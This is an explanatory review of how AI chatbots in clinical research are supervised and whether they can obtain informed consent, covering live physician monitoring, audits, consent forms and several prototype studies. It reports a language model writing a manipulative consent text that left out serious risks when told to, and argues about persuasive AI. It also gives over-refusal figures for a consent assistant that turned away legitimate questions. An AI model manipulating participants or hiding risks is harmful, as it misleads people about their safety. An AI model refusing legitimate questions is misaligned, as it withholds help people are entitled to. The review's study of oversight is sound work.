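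Recording the reason is probably the most useful part of this, because a log of 200 approvals without reasons looks the same whether the investigator studied the evidence or clicked through it. Investigators can still copy the same phrases from entry to entry, so someone has to read the log from time to time.

A handover also needs a trigger, which researchers can write in advance as a fixed rule. *AI-Guided Remission*, the protocol for a 12-week pilot study, describes a chatbot that advises people on activity and footwear after limb reconstruction for diabetes. The researchers planned to replay test cases to check that the rules always gave the same result, count the alerts staff would receive, and compare the triggers with clinicians' judgments. They planned to start enrolling in early 2026 and had no clinical results when they published the protocol.

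A board can read fixed rules, but the rules only cover dangers that somebody foresaw. Staff will also learn to ignore a rule that fires too often. The other option is to have a doctor watch the conversation.

### A doctor watching every conversation

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that ran from April to November 2025 with unusually close supervision. AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google built on its Gemini models, interviewed 100 patients by text before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. It asked about their symptoms and offered possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician.

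People handled recruitment and consent. A coordinator screened patients every day, a member of the research team phoned them, and a research assistant signed each electronic consent form alongside the patient. Clinic staff had already established that nobody needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients because of ethics board constraints, and patients with mental health complaints because AMIE had not been validated for those complaints.

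One of seven specially trained internal medicine physicians followed each conversation live on a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. The physician had to interrupt if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if the AI caused serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Right after the chat, the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes. The patient later saw a different clinician for the appointment itself. The first ten patients served as a pilot, after which the team paused recruitment and read all the transcripts before continuing.

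No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations, which is reassuring but still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Supervisors spoke up three times. One checked symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient did not have one. Another clarified when a patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE when it had mistaken a past operation for a future one. Counting only stops would have missed all three interventions, the first two of which concerned safety.

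Human screening also missed two people who should have been excluded from the study, one because of pregnancy and one because of a mental health problem. This was discovered only when they talked to the chatbot. The reason for the visit in their records differed from what they wanted to discuss.

The second human check was less dependable than the first. Clinicians were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having no chance to read either. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, the transcript went to the trainee and not to the senior physician overseeing the visit. In a busy clinic, the clinician review described in a protocol can easily be missed or left to a trainee. The live supervisors had protected time for the job and completed all their surveys.

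AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and its first choice was correct in 55. Physicians who rated the diagnoses and treatment plans without being told their source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

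The comparison has two weaknesses, one favouring the clinicians and the other favouring AMIE. The clinicians could examine their patients, which AMIE could not. They could also read AMIE's list, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often rested on the judgement of a clinician whom AMIE may have influenced. In 57 per cent of their surveys, clinicians who had read AMIE's output said it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

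AMIE also wrote treatment plans that neither patients nor clinicians saw. This let the researchers evaluate the AI's treatment advice before anyone could act on it, while they ran a trial of another part of the system.

Assigning one physician to each conversation makes sense as a safeguard in early research, but it doesn't save doctors any time. Brodeur and colleagues mention a looser arrangement at Alan Health, whose chatbot Mo answers patients directly, and a physician then has 15 minutes to rate each reply. A patient could act on a bad answer before the physician reads it, so the arrangement suits questions about a rash better than questions about chest pain.

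### What participants are told

Washington asks that consent forms explain what the AI does, whether it is fixed or keeps learning, and whether a person will review its outputs before they influence decisions. Michigan asks for a plain-language description of the AI's role and its possible mistakes, with more detail when the AI is more important to the study. Neither provides standard wording. The consent form for the blood-pressure trial could cover the essentials along these lines: "A computer program will answer your questions in the app. It can be wrong. A member of our team will talk with you before you sign, and you can ask for that person at any time."

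Researchers do not always have to tell participants about AI. Michigan accepts a justification for not doing so, and the MRCT Center suggests that non-disclosure might be acceptable when a fixed algorithm is part of a device that the study does not modify. That exception could not reasonably cover a chatbot.

Actual consent forms often fall well short of this. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su and colleagues, 2026) analysed the forms of 114 AI trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry. In 66 of them, or 58 per cent, the form did not disclose the type of AI or its use. Only 34 trials left the AI method out of their public registry entries, so some teams disclosed more to the registry than to their participants. The forms of 21 trials mentioned no risks, and those of another 42 said there were no additional risks.

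Most forms were also hard to read. Su and colleagues found only 16 that take about ten minutes to read and do not exceed a college reading level. Forms for riskier trials were no easier to read than the rest. Thirteen forms included a picture or diagram, but only one used it to explain what the AI does. Fifteen gave no emergency contact, which is a serious gap if the participant's usual point of contact is software.

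Physicians supervised the AI in only 37 of the 114 trials. This is probably less worrying than it looks, because Su and colleagues rated 62 of the trials as low-risk and just 3 as high-risk. If an AI only sorts data, a doctor may have nothing to approve.

The other figures also have limitations. Researchers may have given participants a later version of the form or explained the AI in person, and nobody tested what the participants understood. The search took place in June 2025, before Washington and Michigan issued their guidance, and only two of the trials named a large language model, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. The study is therefore better evidence of what boards approved in the past than of what they accept now.

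Su and colleagues propose a checklist that would require every consent form to state the AI's type, role and degree of autonomy, give risks the same prominence as benefits, and include at least one diagram that the researchers have tested for comprehension. It would also limit the form to 15,000 characters. Each added disclosure makes that limit harder to meet, so they suggest a short summary with further detail for those who want it. The four experts who rated the checklist scored its rules about data highest, at 4.9 out of 5, and those about readability lowest, at 3.7.

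When a participant leaves a study, the team can delete their records, but removing the influence of those records from a model it has already trained may be impractical. Huang advises researchers not to promise retraining unless they can do it. Of the forms that Su and colleagues read, 51 gave no information about what happens to data after withdrawal, and only 4 offered participants a choice. The blood-pressure team could avoid most of the problem by not training the chatbot on its conversations.

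### Checking 3,000 answers

Suppose each of the 200 participants asks the chatbot 15 questions, and 2 per cent of its 3,000 answers are wrong. If the 60 wrong answers fall at random, each participant has a roughly 74 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 15) of getting 15 right answers. About 52 participants, roughly a quarter of the total, would therefore get at least one wrong answer.

The team might rely on after-the-fact review and audit a random 10 per cent of transcripts. It would read 20 conversations containing 300 answers. If the auditor recognises every error in the sample, the audit should find about 6 of the 60 errors and leave the other 54 uncorrected.

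Such an audit measures the chatbot's accuracy fairly well but does a poor job of protecting participants. It has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding no errors, so the team would almost certainly learn that there is a problem. Its estimate of the error rate would be rough, however. Six errors in 300 answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent, or between 20 and 130 wrong answers in the whole trial.

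The audit is most likely to miss dangerous mistakes when they are rare. Suppose three participants take blood thinners, and the chatbot wrongly tells each of them that the new drug is safe to combine with that medication. A random sample of 20 participants has only a 27 per cent chance of including any of the three.

If staff spoke with all 200 participants before they signed, staff would need to catch only 7 of the 60 errors to correct more than the audit does. If they caught half, 30 errors would remain.

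The number of errors a coordinator would catch depends on what happens in the conversation. A coordinator who only asks whether there are any questions will miss most of them, since participants do not know which answers were wrong. A coordinator who has read the transcript, or who asks participants to describe the drug's risks in their own words, has a much better chance of catching errors but may still miss some, because people who check AI do not reliably notice its mistakes.

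Holding 200 conversations at 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours, while reading 20 transcripts at 10 minutes each takes a little over three. In most drug trials, though, the team has to hold the conversations anyway to meet its legal duties, so the audit can only supplement them.

The team can also use the same three hours better. If it reads the first 20 transcripts instead of a random 20 at the end, it should still find about 6 errors, but it can correct the chatbot before the other 180 people use it. It could then search all the transcripts for words such as "pregnant" or "warfarin" (a common blood thinner) and read the matching conversations in full. This would find the three participants on blood thinners far more reliably than random sampling, as long as they named the medicine.

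Human staff also give wrong answers, but their conversations are seldom transcribed, whereas an auditor can find the chatbot's 60 errors on record. A fair comparison would require recording a sample of staff conversations and marking them the same way.

### When the model changes

The board approves a particular chatbot, but software can change during a trial. The MRCT Center distinguishes "locked" models, which stay the same, from adaptive ones, which keep learning from new data. For adaptive models, it wants boards to ask what limits there are on the changes and to agree in advance what would prompt a new review or a return to an earlier version that worked. Washington adds that a change might affect whether participants want to stay in the study, in which case the team may need to ask for their consent again.

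Michigan's simpler rule requires researchers to get the board's approval before making any change to the use of AI. The rule clearly applies when a team gives its chatbot a new task. It is less clear whether it applies when the vendor updates the underlying model without consulting the researchers, because the update may change the chatbot's answers but not its use.

Huang advises teams to separate changes to the AI's instructions, reference material or tools from changes to the model itself, and both from continuous learning. In one of his sample applications, the researchers lock the model version, its weights (the numbers set in training) and the wording of its instructions before the analysis begins. The blood-pressure team could do the same and ask the board in advance to allow small corrections, such as a new telephone number in the reference documents, but a new model would need a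 new review.

That new review could include a test. The team would need about 150 correct answers in a row on realistic questions to be 95 per cent confident that a new version gives wrong answers less than 2 per cent of the time. Someone who knows the protocol well could do this in an afternoon, which is a small effort compared with the risk of 200 people relying on an untested model.

In the AMIE study, for example, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because the chatbot was responding too slowly. They expected only a minimal loss of quality and may well have been right, but each version had only about 50 conversations. Even with no safety stops in 50 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be nearly 6 per cent. Under Michigan's rule, a team would be wise to get approval before making a switch like this.

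### Project Loom

AMIE did one task while a doctor watched, whereas Project Loom tried to have AI agents carry out almost an entire trial under human oversight. The project was run by i-Cubed, the innovation centre of the Duke Clinical Research Institute. Duke announced its success in February 2026 in *i-Cubed Demonstrates AI-Driven Clinical Trial Automation in Major Proof-of-Concept Study*. Christoph Hornik, i-Cubed's associate director, gave a fuller account in July 2026 in an interview with Abby Proch, a trade magazine editor, published as *i-Cubed Used End-To-End AI In A Proof-Of-Concept Trial*.

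Several technology companies' platforms took part. The agents started from a short outline of a trial, wrote the study documents, prepared the package for the ethics board, looked for participants, screened and engaged them through a chatbot, and transferred and reported the data. This took one to two weeks, while different groups using different systems would normally need many months. People and separate AI systems checked the quality of the work.

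The platforms wrote documents well and moved participants' data into the trial database almost perfectly. But when the task was to find participants, none of them identified the eligible patients in a set of synthetic health records without intervention. Hornik concluded that tasks that seem simple become difficult when they require interpreting complex clinical information. He also found detailed logs essential for working out where a process had failed.

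The kind of mistake an AI makes when screening patients matters to an ethics board. Overlooking eligible patients slows the trial and may unfairly deny people a place, while admitting ineligible patients can injure them, for instance by giving a drug to someone with failing kidneys. Hornik did not specify which mistake the platforms made, and he gave no error rates for any of the tasks. Until a team can show which mistake its AI makes, a listed clinician has good reason to check every patient the AI selects and a sample of those it rejects.

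Loom failed at this job, but Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility* reports that a medically trained AI system accurately sorted eligible from ineligible patients for a rare disease trial and gave valid reasons that staff could audit. The system also found patients whom doctors had been missing. According to Clinical Research News' *AI Tool Adding Speed and Diversity to Cleveland Clinic Trials* (2026), 36.6 per cent of the 30 patients the AI identified were Black, compared with 7.1 per cent of those found through routine screening. This was important because the trial concerned a heart disease whose hereditary form disproportionately affects Black Americans. Only 60 per cent of the AI's patients already had a link to a heart failure specialist, compared with 92.8 per cent of those found through routine screening.

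These numbers are small, and the routine group may have had only 14 patients, since 7.1 per cent is one in 14. Still, they suggest that leaving the search to doctors misses some patients, because doctors tend to recruit those they already see.

Preparation probably explains much of the difference between the two projects. Hornik thought that the Loom platforms' performance depended on workflow design, evaluation methods and training in the field as well as on the underlying model. A board should therefore want results for the AI on the trial's own eligibility criteria, since success in one trial may not carry over to the next.

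Hornik also said that people and AI together appear "substantially more powerful than either operating alone". Emanuel and colleagues expect the opposite for medical care. Loom did not test Hornik's claim, but the project plans to systematically compare human-only, AI-assisted and hybrid workflows in its next phase.

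## Can an AI obtain valid consent?

Most of the rules described so far leave obtaining consent to a person. Whether this is right depends on what makes consent valid and what the person obtaining it contributes.

On the standard account in medical ethics, people give valid consent if they have the capacity to decide, have received the relevant information, understand it, act voluntarily and can communicate their decision. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) uses this list in research on AI and surgical consent. Research usually requires a record of the decision as well. These conditions concern the person who consents, and none of them requires a human to ask for consent. Someone can meet them by reading a consent form alone at home, understanding it and freely signing it. An AI could therefore, in principle, obtain valid consent if it reliably informed people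 and noticed when a condition was not met.

A scripted chatbot has handled consent for 35 families who joined a genetics study, and staff stepped in only when someone needed help. But as of December 2026, there appears to be no published study in which a language model completed consent to medical research without staff involvement.

A scripted, or rule-based, chatbot shows text that people wrote in advance, so an ethics board can read all of it. A language model composes each answer when someone asks, so it can handle unexpected questions but can also invent a risk or leave one out. Consent to research also differs from consent to surgery, because surgery is meant to help the patient, while a trial is meant to produce knowledge and may not help the participant. Most experiments with language models have concerned surgery and other treatment, so their results apply only partly to research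 consent.

### What does a person add?

Giving information is the easiest part of obtaining consent for an AI to take over. A language model can explain a trial in simpler words, translate the explanation and answer questions at any hour. According to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, more than 80 per cent of people in one survey reported better understanding and greater interest after reading GPT-4's summaries of consent forms for cancer trials. Greater interest is not necessarily a good sign, because a summary can raise it by being clearer or by making the trial sound better than it is. The model also made mistakes when it went beyond the original form.

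*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a Korean study of liver surgery in which a language model made the consent text easier to read, but reviewers rated its description of the risks lower.

A good coordinator checks understanding partly by watching the participant, and explains a point again if they frown or go quiet. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, count the inability to read such cues among the weaknesses of language models, and doubt that face-analysis software would fully solve the problem. But a chatbot can still have every participant explain the study in their own words, then go over whatever they get wrong. Human staff often skip this step. Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) point out in *Consent-GPT* that junior doctors taking consent for surgery typically just ask whether the patient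 understands.

Capacity gets even less attention in routine consent. Doctors assume most adults have it, and in surgery the senior surgeon takes over if there is reason for doubt. An AI would therefore mainly need to recognise reasons for doubt, an ability that none of the main experiments with consent chatbots has tested. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built a consent assistant around a study of cognitive training for people at risk of cognitive impairment. Some participants in such a study might well have trouble deciding, but the researchers tested only the quality of the assistant's answers and refusals.

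Voluntariness is the hardest condition for anyone to judge. In a demonstration from the *Consent-GPT* paper, a fictional patient considering sterilisation tells the chatbot that she is unsure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner. The chatbot replies that the decision should be primarily about her and suggests that she talk to a clinician or counsellor. That is a decent answer, but a nurse could also have asked the partner to leave the room, and might have noticed the problem even if the patient had said nothing.

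However, software may reduce another kind of pressure. Giorgi and colleagues note that some people find it hard to refuse a doctor, or want to look like a "model" participant. It is probably easier to say no to a chatbot, or to ask it the same question repeatedly.

An AI is clearly better than staff at keeping a record of the consent conversation, since conversations with staff rarely leave a transcript. A transcript shows what the chatbot told the participant, but not whether someone was pressuring the participant as they typed.

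Someone must also be accountable for mistakes, which is a separate requirement from the conditions of valid consent. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that a trial drug is safe in pregnancy, her consent is defective whoever is to blame, but she still needs somebody to hold responsible. Allen and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that, on many philosophical accounts, an AI cannot "take" consent because it cannot bear moral responsibility. In their 2024 paper, they propose that researchers remain as accountable as if they had sought consent themselves. They also suggest that participants could at first receive compensation for harm without having to prove who was at fault. This approach seems sufficient, because a principal investigator is already accountable for consent conversations that other people hold.

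### The call for a ban

The strongest opposition to AI in consent concerns manipulation. In *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* (2023), Jennifer Bard, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, argues that software can now steer people's choices in ways that they do not notice and that even its programmers cannot explain. She cites a program from 2022 that, over repeated interactions, trained people to prefer an option its designers had picked in advance. She calls for an immediate ban on persuasive AI in research consent until more is known about how to limit the danger.

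Bard's most vivid example is an avatar that takes on the voice, looks and manner of speaking that each participant would find most persuasive. It might resemble a famous scientist for one person and a film star for another. Ethics boards have to approve the materials that researchers show to potential participants, and Bard thinks they cannot approve materials that change for each person.

Bard also worries about who would use such a tool. Drug companies struggle to recruit enough participants and can make a lot of money from an approved drug. In her longer article, *Protecting the Promise to the Families of Tuskegee*, Bard (2023) adds that pressure to make trials more diverse could create an incentive to manipulate the communities that earlier researchers exploited. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. The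 scandal led to today's rules on research consent.

A case study from Germany supports part of her argument. TU Braunschweig's *New paper* describes how researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for three consent texts for a cancer drug's first trial in humans: a standard one, a strictly neutral one, and one that subtly nudged people to enrol. The nudging text emphasised close monitoring and the value of contributing to science, but left out serious risks that the other two disclosed, including bleeding and a heart rhythm disturbance.

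The model did this because the researchers told it to. The experiment therefore shows how easily a sponsor could turn a consent assistant into a recruiter, but not that an assistant would start recruiting without being told to. It also suggests that boards could address the problem without a ban, by reading the instructions that researchers give the model. The German team wants ethics committees to document those instructions along with the outputs. Bard could fairly reply that a board can read an innocent-looking instruction and still not know what the model will say to many different people.

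In their 2024 paper, Allen and colleagues treat her proposal as a call to ban language models from research consent, although her stated target is persuasive AI. They reject a ban because human researchers may also use some persuasion, such as vivid imagery or an offer of payment, and are hard to monitor. Their rule of thumb is that AI should be no more or less persuasive than people.

That rule is hard to apply because enrolment can rise for harmless reasons, such as convenience. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or to staff and testing what they understood. If the chatbot enrolled more people and those people understood less, that would suggest it was persuading them more than informing them.

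### How good is ordinary consent?

Defenders of AI reply that the human process is often poor. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) collect evidence of this in *Inform the uninformed*. In one study, 69 per cent of patients preparing for surgery signed the consent form without reading it carefully. In another, participants in research on technology use could recall less than 10 per cent of the form's information. When a consent form was online and more than 800 words long, 65 per cent of people spent under 30 seconds on it. More than a quarter of participants in a medical study thought they had to accept the consent form to get treatment, even though it listed alternatives.

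Ezekiel Emanuel, the lead author of the JAMA essay in favour of autonomous AI, also criticises consent forms. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) write that the forms are failing because they are long and legalistic, so many participants understand the research poorly.

Participants' understanding looks better when they judge it themselves. Shiely, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Trial participants’ self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets*, found that self-reported understanding can be high for descriptions of random assignment. But people who misunderstand something often don't know it, so a test is better evidence. The study also found that participants disliked some of the descriptions, especially those that referred to gambling or luck.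 A chatbot that compares a cancer trial to a lottery might therefore upset people even if its explanation is clear.

The other reply is that doctors already delegate consent to people who do it badly. Allen and colleagues (2023) cite a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90 per cent of whom had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among Irish surgical interns, 57 per cent had never had a senior colleague formally explain the procedure to them, and 73 per cent had never taken consent under supervision. Many patients give consent on the morning of the operation. Allen and colleagues conclude that where doctors may delegate consent to juniors, delegating it to a language model would likely be better, and that professionals might have a duty to use the model if evidence confirms this.

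Some jurisdictions don't allow delegation. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that physicians may not delegate the duty to give patients the information they need for informed consent. A neurosurgeon had left part of the discussion to his assistant, and the trial judge wrongly let the jury count what the assistant said. The jury sided with the surgeon, but the supreme court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. A court that applies this rule to a trained assistant would be very unlikely to accept a chatbot in the same role.

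The argument from junior doctors is also weaker for research than for surgery. Nearly half of the UK surgeons in one survey finished their consent discussions within 10 minutes, while staff in the genetics study that used a scripted chatbot spent a median of 76 minutes on each consent conversation. Research staff also have to complete training. They may still explain trials badly, but the evidence about surgical interns does not show that they do. And a hospital that learns that its interns don't know the risks of an operation could teach them those risks.

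### Allen's five models

The 2024 paper by Allen and colleagues is the most detailed proposal for using language models in research consent. Consent usually involves a written information sheet and a conversation with a researcher, and the paper describes five ways of adding a model to this process.

| Model | What the language model does | What people still do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
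| Supplement | Answers questions alongside the usual process | Provide the sheet and hold the conversation | Participants still have to wait for an appointment |
| Replace the sheet | Gives each participant tailored information | Hold the conversation | Rules often prescribe the wording of the sheet |
| Replace the conversation | Discusses the study with the participant | Provide the sheet | Nobody sees confusion or hesitation |
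| Replace both | Handles the whole process | Nothing routine | No human safeguard remains |
| Hybrid | Handles consent for those who choose it | Meet participants first, offer the usual process and review reports | Staff and boards have to run two systems |

Allen and colleagues prefer the hybrid. A researcher first meets the potential participant in person to see whether they are suitable and willing. The participant then chooses the traditional process, the language model or both. Those who choose the model get a link to a platform where they can discuss the study with it for as long as they like and sign the consent form. The model writes an information sheet tailored to the participant, which includes anything the conversation left out. It also sends the researcher a report on the participant's questions, concerns and possible signs of confusion. Participants can ask for a follow-up conversation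 with a researcher.

The hybrid model is attractive because it lets people choose how they consent. Someone who distrusts computers can talk to a nurse, while a shift worker can ask the AI questions at 3 a.m. Allen and colleagues accept that this model requires more work from researchers and boards than any of the others, but they see it as a step towards consent with less human involvement, once there is evidence that the AI performs well.

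The hybrid is less cautious than it sounds, because the first meeting takes place before the participant has learned the details of the study and the final conversation is optional. Participants who have misunderstood something may see no reason to ask for it. Allen and colleagues expect people to monitor the AI's conversations closely at first, and perhaps to check all of them. It would be safer to make the final conversation compulsory during that period, as most drug trials would have to anyway.

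### Why can't a board approve every answer?

An ethics board normally approves the information sheet, sometimes down to the exact phrasing, before any participant sees it. It cannot approve a language model's answers in advance, because the model generates them only when a participant asks something, and the same question may get a different answer the next day. A research team could restrict the model to approved sentences, but it would then lose the flexibility that was the reason for using a language model, and a scripted chatbot would be simpler.

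Review boards leave the content of consent conversations largely to the researchers. Allen and colleagues therefore think that boards might be more lenient with a model that replaces the conversation than with one that replaces the information sheet. The board could approve the documents the model draws on, the limits on what it may discuss and a basic script with the minimum information, then audit a random sample of transcripts.

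This is a reasonable compromise, but a chatbot deserves closer review than a human conversation because a faulty one may give every participant at every hospital the same wrong information. A coordinator who misremembers a side effect misleads only the few people they meet that week. A board can also test a chatbot with hundreds of questions before the trial begins, which it could not do with a coordinator.

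### A scripted chatbot that took consent

The clearest example of software obtaining consent to medical research comes from a US study of rare genetic diseases. *Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research* (Savage, LoTempio and colleagues, 2023) describes how families could choose either a conversation with staff or Gia, a scripted chatbot. Geneticists and genetic counsellors wrote the script from the approved consent form, and the hospital's ethics board approved the script. Users tapped prepared replies and could ask for more detail or for a member of staff.

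A ten-question quiz at the end replaced the staff member's judgement of whether users were properly informed. Gia explained any wrong answers and asked those questions again. If a user failed a second time, a team member contacted them. Staff also handled the agreement of children aged 7 to 17.

Between June and December 2022, 54 families chose Gia and 74 chose staff. Consent took a median of 44 minutes with Gia and 76 minutes with staff. The median time from referral to consent fell from 16 days to 5, partly because 37 per cent of Gia's users finished on a weekend or outside 9 a.m. to 7 p.m.

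By the end of the period, 69 per cent of the Gia families had completed the process, compared with 51 per cent of the families with staff. Most of the difference came from families who were still waiting or undecided, 28 with staff and 7 with Gia, so it doesn't mean that staff put people off. The researchers had lost touch with a larger share of the Gia families, 10 out of 54 compared with 8 out of 74.

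Of the 59 people who took the quiz, 57 passed, 45 of them on the first attempt. The most common mistake, which 7 people made at first, was about whether they would benefit from the study. This is a well-known misunderstanding in research, so it is useful for a chatbot to catch it.

The quiz was easy, however. One question asked whether the study had any risks, and the correct answer was that there may be some, so a user could pass without being able to name one. Families who chose to go through staff instead took no quiz, so nobody knows which group understood more. The families also picked their own method, and several of the researchers worked for Invitae, a genetics company that was a partner in the study. The study is good evidence that a scripted chatbot saves time and that a review board will accept one, but weak evidence that it informs people better than staff do.

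Some later papers have described this as a success for language models. Allen and colleagues attributed the 11-day gain to a language model in their 2025 paper, although they had correctly noted in 2024 that Gia gave fixed responses. Members of the same genetics project have since built an open-source successor to Gia, described in *Kauro, a graph-based chatbot for high-fidelity information transmission conversations* (2026). It also follows a script, to keep the board-approved wording the same from one study to the next.

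### Rumi and the online form

Xiao and colleagues built Rumi, a chatbot that falls between a script and a language model. It followed fixed rules to take people through a consent form section by section, used AI to answer questions they typed in their own words, and then recorded whether they consented. They compared it with an ordinary online form in a survey about problematic social media use, and each of the 238 people in the analysis used one or the other.

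Those who used Rumi remembered and understood more of the form. They also felt more equal to the researcher, which supports the idea that software can reduce some of the pressure on participants. They then gave better answers in the survey, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the more equal relationship.

Rumi shows that a partly AI-driven chatbot can obtain consent for a low-risk online study. But it was compared only with a form that people read alone, which is the weakest kind of consent, and not with a researcher who could explain the study and answer questions. The study was also a survey about social media, which carries far less risk than a drug trial.

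### Language models and consent to treatment

The randomised trials of language models in consent have all concerned treatment. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, September 2026) is a systematic review of 33 studies of AI in consent. Of these, 18 tested answers to patients' questions, 10 tested consent documents, and only 5 looked at AI that took part in obtaining consent from people.

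In a Turkish trial, patients due to have coronary angiography (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries) either had the usual consent discussion with a physician or put their questions to GPT-3. The GPT-3 group understood the risks significantly better and was about as satisfied as the physician group. In a Canadian trial, men considering a vasectomy either used GPT-4 before their appointment or had only the appointment. Clinicians rated the GPT-4 group's understanding at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the other group, and the GPT-4 group's consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6.

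Only the Turkish result is evidence of what patients understood. In the vasectomy trial, clinicians judged patients' understanding by impression, and they may have known who had used the chatbot. The men who used it also saw a doctor afterwards, so the trial tested AI as preparation for a conversation with a doctor.

In a small pilot trial, researchers in China gave ChatGPT to some patients awaiting knee replacement. After consent, these patients scored 10.5 on an anxiety scale, compared with 12.8 for patients who had the usual consent process. They were also more satisfied with the information they got before surgery. According to *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, the researchers counted only patients who had the operation and completed all the measures, so the results would leave out anyone the chatbot had frightened out of surgery. Lower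 anxiety is also hard to interpret, since patients can be calm either because they understand the risks or because nobody has made the risks clear.

A British study came closest to replacing the human with a language model. Laypeople and medical staff spent 15 to 20 minutes in a simulated consultation with GPT-4 about an operation. Afterwards, 71 per cent felt sufficiently informed and 57 per cent would recommend the process. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only seven people, and none of the participants was actually facing surgery. The fifth study dates from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

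Dababneh and colleagues had some concerns about bias in every randomised trial they assessed, mainly because patients and staff inevitably knew who was using AI. They searched for studies only up to February 2025, so the review covers models that are now well out of date and probably underestimates how accurately a current model would answer. Even with newer models, nobody has shown how well patients do when a model handles consent from start to finish.

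### Language models and consent to research

Allen and colleagues knew of no prototype language model for research consent when they wrote their 2024 paper. At least two now exist, but neither has been tested with real participants in a published study.

RESPECT, the assistant from Giorgi and colleagues at Stanford, uses GPT-4o-mini. It looks up each question in a set of 36 approved questions and answers and composes a reply from the closest matches. A separate filter is meant to catch questions that it shouldn't answer. These include questions that go beyond the consent form and questions whose answers could influence the participant's decision, such as whether to join the study.

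The researchers tested RESPECT with 100 unsuitable questions and 36 legitimate ones. It declined 97 of the unsuitable questions but also about 11 of the legitimate ones. The same language model, working directly from the consent form without the filter, answered every legitimate question but declined only 90 of the unsuitable ones. Its answers were also closer to the approved answers than RESPECT's were.

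An assistant that turns away almost a third of legitimate questions would send many people back to the staff, which is safe but saves little time and might discourage them. The legitimate questions were all rewordings of ones already in RESPECT's database, so the assistant might do worse with real participants, whose questions vary more. In a low-risk study, the simpler system could be the better choice. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that researchers balance caution against usefulness according to the study's risk, and they designed RESPECT to supplement the usual consent process rather than replace it.

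Trial-Agent, a system from a team at the University of Toronto, uses one language model to draft answers to questions about a trial and another to check them against the trial's documents. In *Trial-Agent*, Chen, Moscatel and colleagues tested it with 100 ordinary questions on each of two real trials, one of an exercise programme for cancer patients and one of a drug to prevent noisy breathing in people who are dying. The AI checker rated the best models 4.84 and 4.94 out of 5 for accuracy.

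The checker's average scores were close to those of human trial coordinators, which is encouraging. But two markers with the same average can still disagree about which answers are wrong, and a single dangerous answer could harm a participant. The results on unsuitable questions are more informative. The system blocked none of the 150 attempts in either trial when it had no instruction to refuse them. A general instruction blocked 142 in one trial and 143 in the other, and a list of forbidden categories blocked all 150 in both. Given these results, a board could reasonably insist on seeing such a list.

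Neither test shows what a participant would understand from the conversation. This matters especially for the second trial, because people near death may be too confused or exhausted to use even an accurate answer.

### Would people accept it?

Some of the resistance to consent obtained by AI is unrelated to the quality of the explanation. In a survey published in 2025, Allen and colleagues gave 376 people in the UK the same conversation about gallbladder surgery. They randomly told each participant that the patient had been talking to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app called Consent-GPT. GPT-4 had written the whole conversation. In every version, the surgeon checked the signed form before operating.

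| Response | AI app | Junior doctor | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 88% | 96% | 98% |
| Strongly agreed that it was valid | 63% | 89% | 86% |
| Would be satisfied with the process | 60% | 93% | 97% |
| Support for suing over a risk nobody mentioned (median, 0–100) | 81 | 71 | 75 |
| Support for suing over a risk that was mentioned (median, 0–100) | 20 | 10 | 10 |

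Most respondents thought that consent through the app was valid, but many would not have been happy with it. The app had an advantage in the story, because the patient could use it for two weeks, while the doctors had ten minutes on the morning of the operation. One respondent thought that a doctor in person might have read the patient's body language and prompted more questions. On average, respondents rated their trust in their doctors to give accurate medical advice at 8.4 out of 10, and their trust in specialised medical AI at 4.1.

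The survey took place in November 2024, and attitudes may have changed since, because many more people now use AI. Nobody in the sample was over 60, although many surgical patients are. The respondents also judged a story about an operation that would help the patient. They might be stricter about a trial, where the hospital wants something from the participant.

If 40 per cent of participants would be dissatisfied with an AI, a study that offers no alternative could lose many of them or make them less willing to report problems later. This is a good practical reason to let people choose a human, although public opinion does not decide whether consent is valid.

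### The missing trial

In April 2025, the research consultant Lindsay McNair said that she had seen interest and pilot projects but no widespread use of AI in consent (Kusterbeck, 2025, *Ethical Considerations if AI Tools Are Used for Informed Consent*). Much of the work since then has been on documents. *Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026) identifies seven uses of language models in consent. Only one is a chatbot that talks to participants, and the others include translation and plain-language rewriting.

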